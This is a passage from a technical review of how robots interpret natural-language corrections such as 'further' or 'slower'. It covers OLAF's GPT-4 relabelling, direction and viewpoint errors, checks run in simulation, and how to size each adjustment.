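In a separate query, GPT-4 determines whether the correction concerns opening or closing the gripper. It then reasons step by step and chooses one of the eight movements. Here it correctly reasoned that the arm had to go back, but wrongly added that it had to go slightly to the left. It still chose the correct movement, 20 units back, because the user had named that direction.

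If the user had typed "move closer to the handle", moving back, right or down would each have fit the correction. GPT-4 would have had to choose among them from the coordinates, one of which it had just misread.

### A fixed step on top of the robot's own action

All the movements GPT-4 can choose from have the same size, 0.2 in the controller's units. Liu and colleagues chose this value because it is close to the average size of the robot's own actions, and they show it to GPT-4 as 20 because whole numbers are easier for it to interpret. GPT-4 therefore chooses only the direction of the change. In another example, the user asks the robot to move "slightly to the left", and GPT-4 interprets this as calling for a small value. But the list of movements contains no smaller step to the left, so "slightly" has no effect.

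The software adds the chosen step to the action that the robot took. The table shows this for "move backwards", with invented numbers in which a minus sign means backwards:

| Robot's own action (forward, right) | Relabelled action |
|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.1) | (−0.1, 0.1) |
| (0.2, 0.1) | (0, 0.1) |
| (0.4, 0.1) | (0.2, 0.1) |

The movement to the right remains, which is sensible because the user didn't object to it. In the last row, however, the robot learns to continue forward at half the speed, so the change has the right sign but the arm still moves the wrong way. Further rounds of correction could fix this, but the experiments used only one. Kwon and colleagues also add a push to the robot's own actions, with a size that depends on the wording, but their policy does not learn from it.

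A single target is also more specific than the correction. *From Action Labels to Sets* (2025) proposes treating a correction as a set of acceptable actions. For "backwards", the set could include every movement further back than the robot's own, so training would not require a difference of exactly 0.2.

GPT-4 chooses the step based on the positions at the moment of the stop, and the software applies that step to all 15 actions. Asking GPT-4 about each action separately takes 15 times as many calls, and on the Square task, which uses the nut and peg, it raised success only from 59.0% to 60.7%, a difference well within the variation between training runs.

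### Four simulated tasks with words alone

For each task, the team trained a policy on 50 demonstrations and then collected further attempts with corrections, 100 according to the main text and 50 according to the appendix. A computer science undergraduate with no robotics experience typed the corrections. The table gives success rates in percent, with the standard deviation over three training runs:

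| Last actions before the stop | Pick Place Can | Threading | Square | Coffee Machine | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 73.6 ± 4.5 | 53.3 ± 3.8 | 41.0 ± 2.2 | 16.0 ± 2.8 | 46.0 |
| Relabelled, no correction in the prompt | 81.3 ± 3.4 | 51.0 ± 0.8 | 44.0 ± 7.2 | 45.3 ± 2.5 | 55.4 |
| Relabelled, short correction | 82.6 ± 1.9 | 51.0 ± 1.4 | 48.7 ± 1.2 | 47.3 ± 1.9 | 57.4 |
| Relabelled, detailed correction | 84.6 ± 3.1 | 60.5 ± 2.5 | 59.0 ± 7.1 | 51.0 ± 1.4 | 63.8 |

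The top row shows the performance of a policy retrained on the same attempts, including the mistakes that made the user press the button. Liu and colleagues don't report how well the original policy did before any correction. The gain of 17.8 percentage points is therefore the difference between two ways of retraining, and the robot's improvement over its original policy could be smaller or larger.

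About half of this gain, 9.4 points, appeared without any correction in the prompt. GPT-4 receives the task and the positions, so it can often infer where the arm should go. The user still contributes, because the stop determines which actions the software replaces. Removing a mistake may also help, even if the replacement is mediocre. Deleting the last 15 actions without replacing them would have shown how much, but the team didn't test this with words alone.

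The average hides a large difference between tasks. On Coffee Machine, relabelling without words produced 29.3 points of the 35.0-point gain. On the other three tasks together, it raised the mean only from 56.0% to 58.8%, while detailed corrections raised it to 68.0%, so most of the gain there came from the user's words.

Detailed corrections give a direction, such as moving left to grasp the cup, while short ones give only an instruction like "Move closer to the cup." Short corrections were on average just 2 points better than none. This makes sense because the task already implies that the arm has to reach the cup. GPT-4 can't reliably determine which direction that is, and "closer" doesn't specify one.

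The success rates are probably too high. The team tested each policy at ten points during training, with 50 attempts each time, and kept the best result. If a policy's true success rate were 50% at all ten points, the best of the ten results would be about 61% by luck. This inflates every row, so it affects comparisons between rows less.

### Choosing a step or writing an action

The team also let GPT-4 write the seven numbers of an action itself. On Square, this gave 49.3%, compared with 59.0% for OLAF's usual method, in which GPT-4 chooses from a short list of options. Liu and colleagues suggest that the list gives the model structure and reduces hallucinations.

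With three training runs per method and a standard deviation of 7.1 points for the better one, the difference of 9.7 points is weak evidence. A t-test on these figures gives a p-value of about 0.14. The two methods also differ in more than one respect, since OLAF's usual method both offers a list and builds on the robot's own action. Two further variants help to separate these effects, and the team tested all four again with data in which a person had also taken over the arm:

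| Corrections | How GPT-4 answers | New action replaces the robot's own | New action builds on the robot's own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | Writes numbers | 49.3 ± 1.2 | 52.0 ± 2.8 |
| Words only | Chooses a step | 54.0 ± 3.5 | 59.0 ± 7.1 |
| Words and takeovers | Writes numbers | 65.2 ± 4.2 | 70.7 ± 4.6 |
| Words and takeovers | Chooses a step | 62.0 ± 3.5 | 76.3 ± 3.5 |

Building on the robot's own action raised success in every row, by 2.7 to 14.3 points. Choosing from a list raised it in three of four comparisons and lowered it by 3.2 points in the other. Combining the two worked best in both settings, so OLAF's design is probably better than letting GPT-4 write the action. But the evidence for starting from the robot's own action is more consistent than the evidence for using a list.

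Writing an action may be hard partly because the prompt doesn't explain how to convert positions, which look like centimetres, into actions, which run from −100 to 100 on the controller's scale. GPT-4 therefore can't calculate whether a value of 20 would overshoot a handle 9 units away. It needs only the direction when it chooses an action from the list.

### When a person can also take over the arm

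A doctoral student with robotics experience provided the takeovers by stopping the arm and then steering it with a 3D mouse. In simulation, plain imitation of these recordings averaged 81.3%, well above the 63.8% that OLAF reached with words alone. Adding OLAF's relabelling raised the average to 86.0%.

Sirius used the same kind of takeovers without verbal corrections and averaged 87.4%. Combining it with OLAF raised the average to 88.3%. Liu and colleagues explain that Sirius gives the relabelled actions so little weight that they have little effect. Still, for someone who can steer the arm, discarding the mistakes seems to work about as well as correcting them.

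This affects how to read the results from a real arm, where every policy learned from takeovers as well as words:

| Task | Plain imitation | OLAF |
|---|---|---|
| Put a can and a popcorn box in a bin | 12 of 34 (35.3%) | 25 of 34 (73.5%) |
| Put a can in a drawer and a box in a basket | 18 of 34 (52.9%) | 24 of 34 (70.6%) |

Chance variation between trials could explain the improvement on the drawer task, but not the one on the bin task. Each figure comes from a single training run. Liu and colleagues observed that the plain policy had learned to release objects too early, which sometimes made recovery impossible. OLAF overwrote such actions, whereas Sirius would have ignored them. The team didn't run Sirius on the real arm or test verbal corrections alone there. The abstract's 20.0% average improvement covers both simulation and hardware, so it includes gains for which a person also steered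 the robot.

OLAF also needs preparation beyond the verbal corrections. GPT-4 requires the positions of all relevant objects as text. The simulator provided exact values, and the real robot used software that estimates them from images. Someone must also write a prompt for each task. Liu and colleagues, who presented the work at a robotics workshop in 2023, describe it as a system for regular non-expert users, but a single student gave all the verbal corrections.

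### Later tests and alternatives

Muttaqien, Motoda and colleagues (2026), in *ORPA*, adapted OLAF to correct a two-armed robot during a task. In a simulated task where the robot passed a cube from one gripper to the other, this raised success from 60.0% without correction to 78.5%, while their own method, ORPA, reached 92.3%. ORPA trains a small network on demonstrations in which software has displaced the object, so that the network learns how far the arm must move after "too left" in each situation. They argue against a fixed step because the same words call for different distances while the robot approaches, grasps and places an object. They also criticise the delay of each call to the language model, but this is a problem only because they made the calls while the robot was moving, whereas OLAF makes them afterwards.

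A policy can also turn a rough direction into a suitable movement. In *Improving Robotic Generalist Policies via Flow Reversal Steering*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) let a person or a model choose only a direction. Moving the arm straight in that direction worked poorly. Their policies produce an action by gradually transforming random noise, so the team runs this process backwards from the straight movement to find the matching noise, and then forwards again. Small errors in the process pull the result towards movements that the policy has learned, such as reaching down for a bowl. A second network can then learn to imitate these choices, which raised success by up to 95 percentage points after less than a minute of training. OLAF's added step also keeps some of the policy's own movement, but nothing checks whether the sum is a sensible movement.

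Bahety, Peri and colleagues (2026) report the least favourable test of OLAF in *OopsieRecover*. They rebuilt OLAF around a newer policy and trained it on five to eight corrections for each of three simulated kitchen tasks. It generally did worse than the same policy trained on human takeovers, because the actions the model selected were "often inaccurate". This is a harsh test, since OLAF's own experiments used many more attempts per task. But even training on takeovers helped only when the objects stood exactly where they had been during the corrections, so a handful of examples was evidently too few for the policy to learn what the person had objected to.

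Bahety and colleagues therefore leave the policy unchanged and have a model write the objection down as a cost:

cost = gate × (correction term + λ × task term).

The gate is 1 when the correction applies and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the weight given to progress on the task. If a mug has hit the coffee machine, the correction term might penalise closeness to the machine, and the gate might be 1 only while the robot is putting the mug down. The policy proposes several movements and the software picks the one with the lowest cost. Like OLAF, the method relies on the moments before the person intervened. If the cost isn't higher in those moments than during the person's correction, the model revises the cost. With a cost learned from one correction about a steam handle, the robot avoided the handle in all ten new scenes, even though the experimenters had first steered it towards the handle.

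## How often the change goes in the right direction

Bahety and colleagues tested their correction about the steam handle by seeing whether the robot then avoided the handle. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues tested most of Hey Robot!'s corrections by checking the new weights and target values. A correction can pass one of these tests and fail the other.

### Three tests of one correction

A comparative asks for more or less of a feature, and a system can get it right in three respects:

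- Quantity: the system changes a number that belongs to this feature, such as the weight on distance from the cup.
- Number: the system moves that number the right way. This can mean down, as in ChatMPC, where a lower γ usually keeps the robot further from vases.
- Behaviour: the robot's next motion has more or less of the feature, as requested.

A correct change to a number doesn't guarantee that the robot will behave as intended. In the first section's table of paths, for example, the arm stayed on its old path when the weight rose from 0.2 to 0.3.

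A robot can behave correctly even if the system chose the wrong quantity. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* gives the example of a robot that carries coffee past a laptop and a phone lying in the same spot. The robot measures its distance to the laptop but not to the phone. It avoids both, and the user is satisfied. Once the laptop is gone, nothing makes the robot avoid the phone.

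The table shows how close each system's evaluation came to one of these tests:

| System | What the team measured | Corrections | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| VoicePilot | Behaviour, as judged by the user | 10 attempts with "faster", "bigger" or "larger" | 7 successful |
| ChatMPC | Behaviour, from plotted paths | 2 sentences in 2 rooms | All 4 changes in the right direction |
| Hey Robot! | Quantity and number together | 6 sentences, 10 tries each | 58 of 60 right |
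| LMPC | User ratings of each response | Chats with 35 users | 26.5% of later turns rated good on unseen tasks |
| ROSETTA | User satisfaction | 116 preferences | Satisfied after 86% |
| QuickLAP | Error of all the weights together | 6 sentences per simulated robot; speech from 15 drivers | Lower error than steering alone, no count of directions |
| Yang and colleagues' method | Whether a sentence matches a known difference between two motions | Unseen sentences for two simulated arms | 84.9% and 82.9% right |
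| FLEX | Quantity | 105 trials of each editing step | 9, 6 and 4 errors |
| DROC, Yell At Your Robot, OLAF | Task success or number of corrections | Varies | No count of directions |

None of these systems has results for all three tests on the same corrections. The user ratings also mix direction with size.

Hey Robot! has the clearest count, but it is weak evidence because the 60 tries repeat only six sentences, and a user needs to know how the system will handle a new one. The model got five of the six sentences right every time. Counting that as five successes out of six gives a 95% interval of 44% to 97% for the success rate, compared with about 89% to 99% if the 60 tries were independent. Even the wider interval assumes that the six sentences are a random sample of what users say.

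Sharma and colleagues' 2022 network has the best figures for behaviour. In simulation, it followed at least 95% of corrections that were about speed or included "stay away", but it had been trained on the kinds of object used in the test.

### Five kinds of error

The system can choose the wrong feature. If QuickLAP matched "move to the right lane" to the lane-keeping feature and raised its weight, the car would stay more firmly in the lane the driver wanted to leave.

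The system can also choose the right feature but reverse the sign. This happens when a planner that minimises a cost receives a formula written as a reward. The prompts for FLEX show how easily this can happen. They contain two example functions for the distance to a book. The grid-world function rises as the robot moves away, up to a limit, while the robot-arm function is 0.4 minus the distance, or zero beyond 0.4, so it rises as the arm gets closer. If a program responded to "further from the book" by raising the weight on each function, one robot would move away from the book and the other towards it. FLEX avoids this problem because it learns the sign of each weight from demonstrations.

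Normalisation can cancel a correct change, as when Hey Robot! raised the ratings for smoothness but raised others by more.

The system can misjudge the viewpoint. If a person sitting opposite a robot arm says "left" and the arm moves to its own left, it moves to the person's right. *Seeing Across Views* (2025) documents a related mistake. GPT-5 had to plan a movement for the left gripper of a two-armed robot and chose "forward", towards a kettle. In that gripper's coordinates, forward led to a collision with a cup, and the correct movement was backward.

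Finally, a correct change may not alter the robot's behaviour if another term in the reward outweighs it. *Towards Autonomous Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Robotic Manipulation with Large Language Models* (2025) discusses a reward that combines an object's distance from its target with a fixed bonus for touching the object. With a bonus of 10, the reward is almost the same for better and worse positions. Suppose that each metre of distance subtracts one point, and that the object can slide the last 20 centimetres only if the arm lets go. Letting go would gain 0.2 points for distance but lose the bonus of 10. If the user says "closer to the target" and the system doubles the weight on distance, the gain is still only 0.4, so the arm holds on. The weight would have to grow more than fiftyfold before the arm let go.

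### Viewpoint, negation and sign

Of these errors, viewpoint has the best measurements for recent models. Xiao, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *LeRF*, asked models questions about images. Some questions concerned directions as the camera sees them, and others took the viewpoint of a person or object in the picture, or of an imagined observer. A separate test asked where things are from a person's point of view, which comes closest to a user's "left". The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

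| Model | Camera's view | Person's or object's view | Imagined view | Separate test, person's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 83.3 | 49.7 | 45.8 | 70.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 81.4 | 55.9 | 53.0 | 77.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high effort | 84.3 | 48.1 | 45.8 | 60.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80.2 | 47.1 | 44.6 | 65.5 |
| LeRF-9B | 74.3 | 54.0 | 55.7 | 74.2 |

In the separate test, the GPT and Claude models in the table were wrong 23% to 40% of the time, so a strong model can't be relied on to convert a user's "left" into the robot's left. These figures aren't error rates for robot corrections, because the questions are about still images and a wrong answer isn't always the opposite direction.

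LeRF-9B is a version of Qwen3.5-9B that Xiao and colleagues trained to draw arrows for front, left and up on the person or object in question before answering. It did better than Qwen3.5-9B from other viewpoints but worse from the camera's. Most of the overall gain remained when the team left the arrows out of both training and testing, so the gain came mainly from the training. The arrows helped most with imagined viewpoints.

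*Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) found that reasoning models did well when the two viewpoints were the same or exactly opposite, but failed at angles in between. The models probably handle a different viewpoint by swapping left and right, which works only for someone directly opposite. A robot would then be more likely to move the wrong way when corrected by a user at the corner of the table than by one facing it.

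Software can avoid much of this difficulty. Given the user's position and the direction they are facing, it can convert their "left" into the robot's coordinates with simple arithmetic. The language model then only has to identify whose left the user means.

"Further from the cup" should be safer than "left", because the distance to the cup doesn't depend on the viewpoint. In *Using Perspectival Words Is Harder Than Vocabulary Words for Humans* (2025), seven models were 91% to 100% accurate at judging whether an object was close to the speaker, although most of them were small or are now old.

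There is much less evidence on negation. None of Hey Robot!'s six tuning requests or QuickLAP's six driving sentences contains "not" or "don't". ChatMPC tested one sentence with "don't", and it nearly repeated a training example. Wang, Su and Xiong's test with altered transcripts shows how much depends on a negation, but not how often a model misreads a correctly transcribed "don't".

How often reward code has a reversed sign is just as poorly measured. *An Automated Reinforcement Learning Reward Design Framework with Large Language Model* (2025) tested whether generated reward code for groups of vehicles runs without errors, but code with a reversed sign can pass that test. Almost 90% of the code passed, and nearly 100% did when the model first analysed the existing code.

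In Hey Robot!, four of the six requests for a new cost function called for terms that weren't on the ready-made list, and one of the 40 tries at those four requests had a reversed sign. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues make a similar mistake in their results, where one sentence swaps the labels for "maximize" and "minimize". The study used GPT-4o-mini, so current models may well do better, but the studies in the first table don't count reversed signs for a newer model.

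### When the robot lacks the feature

A correction can't go in the right direction if the robot doesn't measure what the person is talking about, so the system must first detect when this is the case. Hey Robot! uses a capability assistant to do this. The assistant made two mistakes in a test of five requests against three cost functions, apparently with ten tries for each pair. This is encouraging, although the requests were clear-cut, such as asking the robot to follow a person when it had only a cost term for reaching a goal.

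FLEX uses GPT-4o to edit the robot's list of features in three steps:

1. Add. The model decides whether the existing features cover the correction. If they don't, it names one new feature and writes code to measure it.
2. Generalise. The model summarises the purpose of the correction, then checks whether any feature should cover more objects. Each object comes with a list of properties, so a feature for the laptop can become one for everything labelled "electronic".
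3. Mask. The model considers each feature separately and removes those that the task doesn't need.

The order matters because a new feature may itself need broadening, and the model can judge a feature's relevance only once the feature is in its final form. The robot then learns the weights from demonstrations, on the assumption that people are more likely to demonstrate trajectories with a higher reward.

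The first experiment used seven scenarios in a grid world, each requiring a different combination of the three steps. In one, the robot tracked its distances to the goal and a fridge, and the correction was "Don't burn yourself on the stove." The right response was to add the stove, broaden it to all heat sources and remove the fridge. The team scored the learned reward from 0 for the worst possible behaviour to 1 for the best:

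| Method | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| FLEX | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| One prompt for the whole edit | 0.64 | 0.99 |
| Adding features only | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| Starting with every feature and removing some | 0.43 | 1.00 |

FLEX scored highest or tied for highest in every scenario. The single prompt used the same language model but did worst on the simplest task, which was to add one feature. Splitting the edit into steps therefore seems to make the result more reliable.

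When the team tested each step separately, adding failed in 8.6% of trials, generalising in 5.7% and masking in 3.8%. If these errors were independent, about 17% of corrections would lead to at least one wrong edit. The errors lowered the scores much less than expected at that rate, perhaps because demonstrations can give an unnecessary feature a weight near zero, although they can't make up for a missing one. The 105 trials repeat the same seven scenarios, so they cover little variety in language.

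In a second experiment, a simulated arm carried coffee, a candle or a bowling ball through five stages, with a new correction at each stage. FLEX learned the right reward after one or two corrections and kept it, while the other methods got worse as they accumulated irrelevant features.

Twelve people then typed their own corrections for the simulated arm. They rated FLEX significantly higher than both comparison methods for understanding what they wanted, but not for ease of use. The team later combined these corrections with expert demonstrations on a real arm. FLEX learned the right reward by the end of the sequence, although nobody corrected the real arm while it was moving.

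FLEX doesn't carry out most comparative corrections. If a user says "Stay even further away from the laptop" and the robot already has a feature for the laptop, FLEX has no feature to add. It doesn't use "even further" to adjust the weight, so the arm may keep the same distance until someone demonstrates a wider path. A higher weight might not help either if the model copies the example function for the arm. That function is zero beyond 0.4, presumably metres, so moving further away than that doesn't improve the reward.

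### Checking a change before the robot moves

A robot with a planner can test a correction by simulating it. The software plans one motion with the old values and one with the new, measures the feature that the correction is meant to change in both, and rejects the change if the feature moved the wrong way or not at all. For "be smoother", it would compare the acceleration and turning in the two plans. This takes little extra computation for a robot like ChatMPC's, which already makes a new plan every 0.2 seconds.

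The measurement must not rely on the code that the language model has just written. If that code mistakes closeness for distance, the simulated motion will pass the check even though the arm still moves towards the cup. A separate function that measures the distance in centimetres avoids this.

The best-measured example of such trial runs is in *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026). Language models wrote reward code for simulated agents that had to find keys and open doors in game-like grid worlds. Software briefly trained an agent with each version of the code and checked for warning signs, such as a high reward with few successes. The model then used these results to revise the code. In one task, the success rate rose from 31.2% when the model wrote the code only once to 86.7% when it made revisions.

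However, the single attempt had used a less informative prompt. When both methods received the same instructions, including a list of typical mistakes, revision produced no statistically reliable gain in any of six comparisons across three models and two tasks. Much of the original improvement therefore probably came from the better instructions. A comparative such as "faster" should be easier to check than a whole task, because it specifies which measurement should rise or fall.

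A person's correction can also serve as a check. Bahety and colleagues compare the cost before and during the correction, which should catch many reversed signs.

Simulation can't catch every error, because the software tests the change against its own interpretation of the sentence. If it takes "left" to mean the robot's left, the simulated arm moves that way and passes. Restating the change to the user fills this gap but has different weaknesses:

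| Error | Simulating the change | Restating it to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong feature | Misses it | Can catch it |
| Reversed sign | Catches it with a separate measurement | Misses it if the description comes from the sentence and not the code |
| Change cancelled by normalisation | Catches it | Usually misses it |
| Wrong viewpoint | Misses it | Can catch it if the description names a landmark |
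| Change outweighed by another term | Catches it | Usually misses it |

If the robot says "I'll move towards the window" instead of "I'll move left", the user can tell whether it has interpreted "left" from the wrong viewpoint. The later driving system by Martinez-Baselga, Mustafa and Alonso-Mora asks users to confirm a description of each change. It is uncertain how many errors users would catch, since one VoicePilot participant asked for "slower" when the task was a large scoop and still reported success. The robot could also describe the simulated result, for example "I'll pass 5 centimetres further from the cup", so that the change is checked both in simulation and by the user.

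Asking the user a question makes sense when a correction has several plausible meanings. FLEX instead prompts the model to pick the most likely object. QuickLAP has a confidence value for each feature, and a low value could trigger a question, but Abi Nader and colleagues use it only to give the steering more influence. The studies of the systems in the first table don't test whether questions prevent wrong movements, so the argument for asking them is based on the high error rates for viewpoint.

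A robot could plan a motion for each possible meaning of a correction and ask the user only if the motions differ, since asking every time would be tiresome. If the user stands behind the robot and faces the same way, "left" is the same direction for both, so the robot need not ask. If they face each other, the two motions go in opposite directions, and asking "your left or mine?" takes less time than moving the wrong way and being corrected again.

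## How large the change should be

A robot told to move "slower" has to choose a specific speed, but the speaker rarely has a number of degrees per second in mind. Asking "how much slower?" therefore helps less than asking "your left or mine?", which can settle the direction of a correction.

### What "slower" and "a bit slower" mean

Linguists call words such as "tall" and "warm" gradable. On a common analysis, such an adjective links a thing to a degree on a scale. *Measurement scales* describes a scale as a set of degrees with an order and a dimension, such as height. The LibreTexts chapter *Degrees* explains that gradable words combine with "very", form comparatives and, if the scale has a unit, often accept a measure phrase, as in "6ft tall".

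In the linguist Christopher Kennedy's analysis, which *Kennedy's Measure Function Approach* summarises, the comparative ending "-er" means only that one degree exceeds another, however small the difference. Adding a measure phrase, as in "10 centimetres further", would specify the difference.

"A bit" leaves the size of a change vague, but such words may still follow a rule. *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (2026) cites a 1959 survey by Cliff in which adverbs such as "slightly" and "extremely" could act as stable multipliers of an adjective's intensity. If degree modifiers also multiply the size of a correction, the robot first needs a size for a plain "slower". The ranges that Kwon and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini can be read as multipliers. Their midpoints are 0.4 for "slightly", 0.65 for "more" and 0.9 for "much", so "slightly" is about 0.6 times "more", and "much" is about 1.4 times "more".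 The same multipliers might work on another robot, though it would probably need a different value for "more".

The size of the change also depends on the scale being adjusted. Kennedy and McNally argue in *Scale Structure, Degree Modification, and the Semantics of Gradable Predicates* that the meaning of a degree modifier depends on whether the scale is open or closed, and on whether the standard is absolute or relative to the context. A gripper's opening has a minimum and a maximum, so "completely closed" and "half closed" have definite values. Distance from a cup has a minimum, where the arm touches the cup, but no maximum, so "much further" has no natural limit. An arm moving at 30 degrees per second can slow down by at most 30 degrees per second, but it can speed up until it reaches the limit of its motors.

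How large a change a correction calls for depends on the situation. "A bit further" might mean 3 centimetres for a robot arm moving past a cup and half a metre for a car passing a cyclist.

### The smallest change a person notices

A change in the right direction is of little use if the person can't see it. Danilova, Takahashi and Mollon (2020), in *How does the human visual system compare the speeds*, briefly showed 19 people two patches of moving dots at different speeds. People needed one speed to be about 1.4 times the other to tell them apart reliably. In a preliminary experiment with five trained observers, the ratio needed was larger at low speeds and roughly constant at higher ones.

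If the same ratio applied to a feeding robot, an increase from 30 to 35 degrees per second, a ratio of only 1.17, would be too small to notice, while an increase to 50 would be obvious. This fits what Padmanabha and colleagues observed before they introduced their coarse scale. The top two steps of that scale may also be too small, since they raise the speed by only a third and a quarter.

The ratio of 1.4 is only a rough guide for robots. Someone correcting a robot arm compares its motion with a memory of the previous one, which makes the task harder, but can watch for longer than the people in the experiment. People also differ. In *The role of eye movements in perceiving vehicle speed and time-to-arrival*, the average noticeable difference for participants at a simulated or real roadside was 18 km/h, with a standard deviation of 12. *A comparative analysis of perceptual noise in lateral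 and depth motion* cites repeated findings that differences in speed are harder to notice when an object moves towards or away from the observer. A spoon moves towards the person eating, so a bystander may notice a change in its speed that the person eating doesn't.

The dependence on starting speed extends beyond dots. *Selecting the Appropriate Speed for Rotational Elements in Human-Machine Interfaces* found it for rotating shapes on a screen, and *Weber's Law in walking* found it for 39 adults who felt a difference in speed between their legs on a treadmill. This is a good reason to multiply a speed rather than add to it. With a factor of 1.4, an arm's speeds would be 10, 14, 20, 27, 38, 54 and 75 degrees per second, and each step should be about equally easy to see.

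A change that people do notice can also affect how they see the robot. In *Safe, Fluent and Acceptable Motion Generation and Execution for Human–Robot Interaction* (2026), participants rated a robot that slowed down during an avoidance manoeuvre as more hesitant, weaker and rougher. The distance it kept had no strong effect on most ratings. Someone who says "slower" to get a gentler motion could therefore get one that seems rougher, at least if the robot brakes partway through.

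### Why the same change of weight has unequal effects

Even when the system knows how far the arm should move, it may not know which weight would produce that movement. Suppose the shortest path leads right past a cup. The arm chooses its distance d from the cup, in metres, by minimising

d² + w(1 − d)².

The first term pulls the arm towards the short path, and the second towards a target distance of 1 metre. At the minimum, the slope 2d − 2w(1 − d) is zero, so

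d = w/(1 + w).

The table shows what happens when a correction doubles the weight, and which weight would move the arm exactly 10 centimetres further away:

| Weight | Distance | Distance after doubling | Gain | Weight for 10 cm more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 20 cm | 33 cm | 13 cm | 0.43 |
| 1 | 50 cm | 67 cm | 17 cm | 1.5 |
| 4 | 80 cm | 89 cm | 9 cm | 9 |
| 8 | 89 cm | 94 cm | 5 cm | 89 |
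| 10 | 91 cm | 95 cm | 4 cm | none |

Doubling the weight from 1 to 2 moves the arm 17 centimetres, but doubling it from 10 to 20 moves it only 4. At a weight of 10 the arm is already within 9 centimetres of its target, so no larger weight can move it another 10 centimetres closer. The effect of adding a fixed amount varies even more. Adding 2 to a weight of 1 moves the arm 25 centimetres, while adding 2 to a weight of 10 moves it 1.4. Hey Robot! also turns a user's request into importance ratings and divides them by their mean, which changes the other weights too.

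Changing the target value works better here. With a target of ψ in place of 1 metre, the minimum is at

d = ψ·w/(1 + w).

For a given weight, raising ψ by 10 centimetres now moves the arm the same distance whatever the old target was. The arm moves 9 centimetres at a weight of 10, 5 at a weight of 1, and only 2 at a weight of 0.25, because at that weight the target has little effect on the arm's position.

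The gap between the measured distance and the target indicates which number to change. If the arm has nearly reached its target, only a new target can move it much further. If it stays far short, the weight is too low, and raising the target alone will have little effect. For "further", "slower" and "higher", it is usually better to change the target, provided its weight is high enough. For "smoother" and "stick to the path", the correction has to change the weight, because the target for unwanted acceleration or deviation is already zero.

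### Six ways to choose the size

The systems use six approaches, some of them in combination:

| Approach | Example | Precision | Corrections | Training data for the size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free number from the language model | Target values in Hey Robot! | Any value, but it can vary between identical requests | One if the guess is good | None |
| Coarse scale | Speeds from 0 to 5 in VoicePilot | No whole-number level between two steps | Few, as there are only six levels | None |
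| Fixed step | Factor of 2 in ChatMPC | Limited by the step, whatever the wording | More for larger changes | None |
| Learned meaning | "Move a bit to the left" in Yell At Your Robot | As consistent as the operators' movements | One or more for each familiar phrase | 3,236 to 41,517 demonstrated movements per task |
| Shift with a confidence | QuickLAP | Depends on how well the confidences match the errors | Up to four in the simulated drives | None, but each sentence needs a push |
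| Repeated correction | "A bit more" in DROC | Limited by what the user notices | Several | None |

Letting the language model choose any number is the most flexible option, but the numbers can vary widely, as VoicePilot's early steps of 5 and 20 did. A coarse scale makes such variation less likely. A fixed step, as in OLAF's relabelling, removes the variation, but it also means that degree modifiers such as "slightly" have no effect.

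A learned meaning of "a bit" can reflect what people do after saying it, but it averages over people who mean different amounts. LMPC's user labels could have been used to separate these people, but the trained model treated everyone as a top user.

A robot with target values can sensibly base the size of its first change on the degree modifier, such as "a bit" or "much", and then adjust the value after each further correction. The first change needn't be accurate if the robot handles the user's next remark well.

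### Correcting until the size is right

Suppose an arm passes a cup at 10 centimetres. The user wants 37 and will accept anything from 36 to 38, but says only "further" or "too much". The table follows three rules for choosing the step, with all distances in centimetres:

| Correction | Fixed step of 10 | First step of 10, halved after each reversal | First step of 40, halved after each reversal |
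|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 50 |
| 2 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 3 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 4 | 30 | 35 | 35 |
| 5 | 40 | 37.5 | 37.5 |

With the fixed step, the arm alternates between 30 and 40 forever. A fixed step of 2 would get it to 36, but only after 13 corrections. Both halving rules satisfy the user after five.

In the last column, the arm overshoots straight away and the user says "too much", which places the wanted distance between 10 and 50 centimetres. Moving to the middle of that range leaves an error of at most 20 centimetres, and each further remark halves that limit. A large first step therefore requires no extra corrections here.

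Too large a step can be dangerous when the robot is moving towards something. If the user asks an arm to move away from a cup, overshooting wastes space. But if the arm is 30 centimetres from the cup and the user asks it to come closer, a 40-centimetre step takes it into the cup. First steps towards a person or an obstacle should therefore be smaller, even if the user then has to say "closer" more often.

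Halving the step requires the software to store the size and direction of the last one, and Yell At Your Robot's low-level policy has no such record. The step must also be able to grow again. If the user now fills the cup with hot coffee and wants 60 centimetres, 2.5-centimetre steps would take nine more corrections. If the step instead doubles every time the user repeats a direction, the arm passes 60 centimetres on the third correction and can then approach it from the other side.

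Five corrections are acceptable only if each one is quick. They would take almost five minutes at LMPC's median of 56 seconds per turn, while QuickLAP's processing would add at most half a minute in total. Halving the step stops being useful once the user can no longer see the difference, because their next "further" or "too much" would be a guess.

### "Move the arm up" without a number

*LLM Granularity for On-the-Fly Robot Control* (Wang, Robbiani and Guo, 2024) compares commands with and without numbers. The language model Llama 3 70B received each command as typed text and called a function that set the joint positions of a Sawyer robot arm. The command "Rotate the base 90 degrees" put the base joint at 1.57 radians (90 degrees).

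Wang and colleagues report that "move the arm up" produced small joint movements, which they consider sensible for safety, but their printed log shows one joint turning from 1.16 to 0.07 radians, or about 62 degrees. The model had set all seven joints to zero. The small numbers are the joints' final positions, not the distances they moved. They list exactly the same final positions for "move all joints to 0".

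In a second test, the model set the position of the arm's hand. The command "Move the arm up" raised the hand 50 centimetres but also moved it 49 centimetres sideways, because the model chose new values for all three coordinates. A command that named a position brought the hand to within about 5 centimetres of that position.

The team sees a good sign in the model's question about how far up the arm should go, but according to the log, the question came only after the arm had moved. These are single attempts with a 2024 model, so they can't establish an error rate. In them, the model generated absolute positions when the command called for a change from the current one, a mistake that has little to do with the meaning of "up". A function that accepts only a change in height would have prevented both the large joint movement and the sideways one.

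### SAS-Prompt: finding the numbers from past trials

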